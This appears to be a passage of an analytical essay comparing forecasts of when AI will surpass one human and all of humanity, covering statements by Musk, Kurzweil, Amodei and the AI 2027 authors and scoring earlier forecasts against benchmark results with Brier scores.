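| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029: a machine passes the Turing test | 2045: the machine intelligence created that year is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 | 16 |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | End of 2025: smarter than any one human | About 2029: more total computing than all humans | 3 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 2027: can do the work of an AI researcher | By 2030: far beyond human ability | Up to 3 |
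| Masayoshi Son, June 2024 | 2030: one to ten times as smart as people | 2035: 10,000 times as smart | 5 |
| Eric Schmidt, April 2025 | 2028 to 2030: equals the best person in every field | About 2031: smarter than the sum of humans | 1 to 3 |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027: smarter than any human | 2030 or 2031: smarter than all of humanity | 3 to 5 |

Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, has an unusually long gap of 16 years because his later milestone, which he calls the singularity, is far above the all-humanity level. In the same book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he calculated that the computing power added each year in the early 2030s would roughly equal that of all human brains. By the labour count, he expected a gap of only a few years, close to Musk's. His calculation assumes, as Moravec's did, that software keeps up with the hardware.

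Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in technology companies, comes closest to stating the one-to-three-year gap between the same two milestones. His reasons for the forecast were that AI was taking over programming, including the programming of AI, and that companies kept making their systems larger. He called the forecast the "San Francisco consensus" because the people who believe it live there, so he was reporting what people in the industry were saying in 2025 as much as making his own prediction.

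Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* that huge numbers of automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. His argument relies on the same feedback as the growth models and assumes high returns to research. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than people, and does not explicitly compare it with humanity as a whole. He has since started an investment fund based on his view of AI, so he gains if investors come to share it.

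Son runs SoftBank, one of the largest investors in AI. In 2017 he predicted that a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000 by 2047, according to 24sata's *Jezivo proročanstvo umjetne inteligencije*, a Croatian news article. He also expected computers to surpass people on IQ tests within a year, which The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts as a miss. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with 100 as the average and most people within 15 points of it, so a score of 10,000 has no meaning. "10,000 times as smart" is just as poorly defined, so one can't tell whether it is above or below the all-humanity level.

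The AI researcher Andrew Critch has given a date only for the earlier milestone. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put a 20% chance on AGI arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance on it arriving before the end of 2029. If it did not arrive in 2025, his figures imply a 75% chance that it will arrive between 2026 and 2029 (60% out of the remaining 80%).

In that essay, he expects that if people survive the arrival of AGI, machines may gradually take over enough industries to run an economy without humans. He puts most of the risk from this between 2030 and 2040, which is the closest he comes to giving a later date. An economy run without humans is close to the economic reading of the all-humanity level, so this range suggests a gap of more like a decade. He does not state a gap of one to three years in the essay.

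### Musk's dates

Musk has given both dates more often than anyone else, and he has already missed at least one deadline. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that by early 2024 his date for "full" AGI was 2029. The table lists his statements from April 2024 onwards.

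| When Musk spoke | AI surpasses any one person | AI surpasses all of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | In five years (2029) |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | No date given | In around five years (2031) |
| August 2026 | End of 2027, for anything digital | No date given |
| September 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, in all fields | No date given |

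Musk made the January statement at Davos, and NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) also reports it. In July he told *The Economist* that AI might exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in about five years, according to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026) reports that he gave the August date in a reply on X to the head of a software company.

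The September date was also a reply, this time to a 2021 prediction by the AI researcher François Chollet that nearly every science would in effect become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative, according to Jin (2026) in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*. Mehta (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that a larger role for AI in research would not mean it had mastered every discipline. Chollet's forecast is about how scientists will work, so he and Musk were not really predicting the same thing.

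Both of Musk's dates have moved later about as fast as time has passed. In the 29 months from April 2024 to September 2026, his date for AI surpassing any one person moved two to three years later. His date for AI surpassing all of humanity was five years away in April 2024 and still five years away 27 months later. The gap between the two dates has stayed at roughly three to four years. This could mean that Musk has a settled view of what happens after AI reaches the single-human level, or just that he likes to use round numbers such as "next year" and "five years".

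Musk gave his reasoning in April 2024, which *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reprints in full. He said that the amount of AI hardware coming online was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, and he expected the total "sentient compute" of AI to exceed that of all humans. At tenfold growth a year, AI labour would multiply about 2,000-fold in the three and a third years between his dates. To reach eight billion human-equivalents by the end, AI would have to start with about four million, which is not far from Epoch AI's estimate of seven million for OpenAI alone. The gap between Musk's dates is therefore about what the argument from computing power implies. But he exaggerated the growth in hardware, since the tenfold growth in that argument includes better algorithms.

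### Did Musk's 2025 date come true?

Marcus says it did not, and Musk seems to agree, since in January 2026 he was still predicting that AI would become smarter than any human.

Musk never said what would count, so whether he was right depends on how his prediction is read. If AI had to match people at every task, he was wrong, because people could still do many tasks that AI couldn't. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still failed about half of the software tasks that take skilled people 12 hours. If AI only had to beat any one person on average, someone could argue that it did so in 2025, since no individual knew as much law, medicine, chemistry and programming as that year's language models. To test this, someone would have to choose a list of tasks, decide how much each one counts, and give people and machines the same time and tools. Nobody did this before the deadline, and readers could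 suspect anyone who made a list afterwards of picking tasks to get a particular answer.

Marcus has tried to make such claims testable in advance. He twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply. At the end of 2024 he proposed ten challenges for AI to the policy researcher Miles Brundage, some that ordinary people could meet and others that only exceptional people could. In September 2026 he thought AI had solved approximately none of them. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the field, so other judges might be more generous. Still, a list like this is a much better test for the end of 2027 than a phrase such as "smarter than any human".

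Musk's newest dates are also for different abilities. "Anything digital" leaves out physical work, so it is easier to achieve than "all fields" if the fields include plumbing and surgery. If AI can do all office work by the end of 2027, he could claim that his August prediction came true while the September one was still undecided.

The all-humanity date has another problem if it refers to economic output. Musk expects at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years, according to Jin. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use comes close to 1% of a person's productivity, and that this is hardly improving. If he is right, robots will contribute little to world output by 2031, however capable the software is.

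Musk's other forecasts have usually been too early as well. Morris lists self-driving cars that Musk repeatedly said were about to arrive, a flight to Mars planned for 2024, and a Tesla truck that came more than two years late. Marcus argues that these errors all help Musk's share prices. In April 2024 Musk was also looking for investors in his AI company, xAI. These financial interests are a good reason to discount his dates, but they can't explain every prediction that was too early, since Simon, Minsky and Good had no AI shares to sell.

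### Laboratory leaders and researchers in 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then is the end of 2032. In September 2026 he said that a year earlier he had not thought the field was on a short path to superintelligence, but that now "it may happen". Marcus was unimpressed because Altman had claimed 13 months earlier that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a doctorate could. OpenAI needs investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing, so Altman, like Musk, has an interest in predicting early dates.

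Dario Amodei's forecasts show how much a prediction depends on the threshold it sets. In 2023 he said that within two or three years, an hour's conversation with a model might be like talking to a generally well-educated person. *The case for AGI by 2030*, an online discussion, quotes this next to his later forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Many people would say the 2023 forecast came true on time. The later forecast sets a much higher threshold. It also nearly merges the milestones of matching any single human and matching all of humanity, because the geniuses would arrive in large numbers from the start.

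Anthropic as a company has predicted AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a testable claim and gives it about a 6% chance, while crediting the company for making a prediction at all. Anthropic's own automation index supports the sceptical view. It showed Claude leading about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026, and getting from there to the predicted systems in a few months would require much faster change than any measured so far.

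Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He considers AI already superintelligent in mathematics in many ways, but still weak in some matters of common sense. If AI must match a person at every skill to reach the single-human level, its strength in mathematics is poor evidence that it is close. In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and might create a runaway loop.

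People at companies that would benefit from excitement about AI don't all give early dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI would start to emerge in five to ten years. According to NDTV Profit, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, thought that in the next 10 to 20 years AI could take over the remaining work that people do.

Some well-informed people have changed their minds within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. He was judging what agents could already do, which doesn't by itself give a new date for AGI. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier within about a year. At the end of 2025 his group pushed its dates back to around 2030, with superintelligence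 in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group moved them closer again in 2026.

Astral Codex Ten's *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work* quotes Scott Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027. A probability is easier to score fairly over many predictions than a single date. One reader proposed to test the forecast with a bet on whether employment in knowledge-based fields would fall by 5% by the end of 2027. The bet would measure employment rather than AI's abilities, so it could miss AGI if AI became able to do 90% of these jobs in December 2027, before any employer had replaced anyone.

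Alexander expects a delay between the ability and its use, although AI could shorten it by helping with its own adoption. On Astral Codex Ten, he calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer delay, and it accounts for much of the probability he gives to a delay of more than three years. People betting on AGI therefore need to agree, before the deadline, on a test of what the system can do. Employment figures would be more useful for a bet on when AI will match humanity's economic output.

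## How recent forecasts of AI progress scored

A prediction's resolution criteria are the conditions that decide whether it came true. For example, the prediction-market question *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* required an AI to reach a gold-medal score in that year's contest for school students, under the same time limits as the human contestants. Reliable publications also had to report the result within a month.

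In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI had tested an experimental language model in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. That appears to meet the market's conditions, but it would not settle Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, because the public could not use the model. Even precise criteria can still leave some doubt. The Olympiad's president said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including whether people had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

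The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win gold, so their Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84.

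One bad score proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. A better test is whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts with known outcomes.

No agreed criteria like the Olympiad's exist for judging when AI matches any single human or all of humanity, so survey organisers sometimes ask forecasters to predict people's verdicts instead. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel will settle its AGI question by a vote. These questions will have clear answers, but ones that depend on people's opinions as well as on AI.

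The panel's scenario question asks for vote shares instead of probabilities, so the answers also don't show how sure people are and can't be used to calculate a Brier score. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* points out that someone who is 51% sure the share will be 30% gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure.

### Forecasts that were too slow

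The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 to be resolved. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

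| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better on all four than either group expected. But the four mistakes are probably related, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to make all of them.

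The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that extends the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so its accuracy is not strong evidence that extending trends is a good way to predict AI progress.

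AI overtook the forecasts of the institute's newer panel even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% when the institute published the forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the experts had expected the best AI to solve two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was clearly too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

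In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is close to METR's average since 2019 but much slower than the recent rate of about four months, so the experts may have given too much weight to the older data.

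*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a forecaster's January prediction of the year's 50% time horizon already looked too low by early March.

### A survey that came closer

AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast how AI would progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

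| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
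| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The survey's starting revenue figure was several months old, but even with a newer one, the two- to threefold annual growth that many forecasters assumed would have given at most about $19 billion.

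The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

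### How AI 2027 was graded

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. The group estimated a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions, where 1 means that events matched the predicted pace and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

For example, the scenario predicted that AI companies would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after its publication. OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, reached $500 billion in October, six months after publication, so its value grew at about a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, a rise of less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted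 $18 billion.

The overall grade depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters instead combined the results within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. They did this because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This is a sensible choice, but they made it while grading their own work.

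One of the lowest grades is for how much AI speeds up software research. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the scenario had overestimated this speed-up for early 2025 because METR had not yet published its study in which AI slowed programmers down. The low grade therefore mostly reflects a lower starting point, not slower improvement since then, according to a reply on Second Thoughts. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had first published, which contained an error.

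The authors also used the grade to adjust their dates. In the scenario, the takeoff lasts through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the grade, 0.65, gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, so the takeoff lasts about a year and a half instead of one year. This assumes that an intelligence explosion would fall behind the scenario by the same proportion as ordinary progress did in 2025, which the grades cannot show.

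In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%, with Kokotajlo settling on about 75%. Some of the change comes from grading different predictions. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified that had done so badly, and its computing predictions for late 2025. It found the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. The section on mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects and makes a major effort to get more computing power, was less accurate.

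### How the authors' dates moved

Many readers thought the authors expected AGI by 2027. Lifland said on AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that the median had moved later by the time they published. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. A forecaster can think 2027 is more likely than any other year and still expect AGI later, because the later years combined have a higher probability.

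AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both men's median dates for AGI.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The same post objects to articles in The Guardian, The Independent and other newspapers that made Kokotajlo's change of mind look larger than it was. The articles compared the year previously given as most likely with a new model's output, and treated Lifland's inputs to the model as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median moved later by less than three years between April 2025 and January 2026.

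In April 2026 both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. A much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

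Their reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If so, the acceleration came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the estimate covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They have good reason to keep their ranges wide, since one estimate moved their dates this much.

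### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

In 2023, Ngo listed ten things he thought AI would more likely than not be able to do or have brought about by the end of 2025. He guessed that most would take about two years, and he added nine months because he expected others to use different standards. Someone set up prediction markets for the list, but few people traded on them. Ngo specified few tests, so most of the verdicts in the table are rough judgements.

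| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level awareness of its own situation | Unclear | Models could describe what they were, but there is no agreed human level |
| Beats any human at writing multi-step plans | Untested | This would need a broad comparison, such as Ngo's example of business plans |
| Reviews papers better than most peer reviewers | Unclear | There is no agreed measure of a good review |
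| Designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Mostly right | Coding agents could build and publish simple apps, usually with some direction |
| Beats any human at any office computer task that takes ten minutes | Wrong | The best OSWorld score was 72.6%, on simple tasks |
| Writes prize-winning stories and publishable books | Unclear | The answer depends on the prize and the publisher |
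| Makes coherent five-minute films | Probably wrong | People generally had to join short clips together |
| Passes the 2023 tests of whether AI can copy itself and survive unaided | Unclear | Evaluators had moved on to other tests |
| 5% of American adults report romantic or sexual chats with AI, and 1% a strong attachment | Plausible | The result depends on how a survey words the question |
| AI agents cooperate without training for it | Plausible | Agents shared out work, but outsiders can't check their training |

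Ngo also expected the best humans to remain better than AI at writing novels, following a plan over several days, making scientific breakthroughs and doing manual work. All four predictions appear to have held at the end of 2025.

He considered each prediction at least slightly more likely than not, so even a well-calibrated forecaster might have got four of the ten wrong. The clearest failure was the claim about "any" ten-minute task, because a single weakness is enough to make it false. The same is true of forecasts that AI will match any human at every task.

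### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. She estimated how much computing the training would take from several biological comparisons, such as how much computing a human brain does in a lifetime and how much evolution did. She then projected the price of computing, how much people would spend, and how much algorithms would improve. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

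Cotra's projections of prices and spending were close to what happened. She underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a reader quotes in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. She assumed that they would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual improvement yields 3.7 times as much from the same hardware, while 200% yields 243 times as much. Her 30% figure came mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task, on which progress was slower than at the frontier of AI.

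A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have kept Cotra's estimate respectable. If she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to reach a similar date. The commenter noted that her 2022 revision listed about five changes that brought the date closer, so she had other inputs she could have adjusted. Alexander replied that no other study of algorithmic progress existed when she did the work. His explanation seems more likely to me, since Cotra had said she was least sure of that input. She later came third among the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey.

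Her date itself has not failed, because 2050 is still far off. Only one of its inputs has.

### Too low on tests, too early on human-level AI?

These results seem to suggest that forecasters expect general human-level AI too early and sometimes underestimate how well AI will do on tests. Superforecasters and the institute's experts predicted scores that were too low on AI benchmarks, but the AI Digest group was close on several, and both that group and *AI 2027* predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified.

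The two mistakes also come mostly from different people. Superforecasters were the most pessimistic about benchmarks and gave AGI only a 1% chance by 2030. Musk made the opposite mistake, predicting a date, 2025, that proved too early.

The second half of the pattern is almost inevitable, because as long as AI has not reached the single-human level, every forecast of that level whose date has passed was too early. Simon's 1985 deadline has passed, but we cannot yet judge the median forecast of 2061 from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. If AI reaches that survey's standard in 2031, the forecast will have been 30 years too late.

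The forecasts people remember are also an unrepresentative sample. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 post about the next five years that turned out largely right. Among its errors, the post predicted American chip export controls and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy later than they happened. *2025 in AI predictions* includes bold claims that failed, such as a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year.

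The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) keeps the original wording of every forecast in the annual report and grades each one a year later. Of the ten made in 2025, it counts two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. The report's staff grade the forecasts themselves, and their judgement matters most for the "partly right" grade, which half of the forecasts received.

Changing definitions make the dates harder to compare. The AGI medians recorded for Kokotajlo include a date for a "point of no return", one for the automation of 99% of remote jobs and, more recently, one for AI that matches the top experts. Some of the movement in his dates may therefore come from changes in what was being forecast.

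Test scores could still plausibly improve faster than general ability, because benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with quick and clear feedback, while real research involves huge codebases and many jobs at once. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue results are evidence against this, since customers paid almost twice as much as forecasters expected. Few questions have resolved, and many of them concern the same few years of language models, so the pattern is at most a reasonable guess.

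The early dates will soon be tested. Anthropic forecast that a "country of geniuses" would arrive in early 2027, and Redwood Research expects that forecast to be clearly proven false by the middle of that year.

No forecast of the gap between AI matching any single human and AI matching all of humanity has resolved yet. The closest one that could resolve soon is Lifland's December 2025 forecast, which gave a 60% chance that ASI will follow the automated coder within three years. If the automated coder arrives in 2027, the forecast will resolve by 2030. Lifland's Brier score will be 0.16 if ASI arrives within the three years and 0.36 if it doesn't. Either score would be weak evidence about his skill at forecasting takeoff, because it would come from a single forecast.
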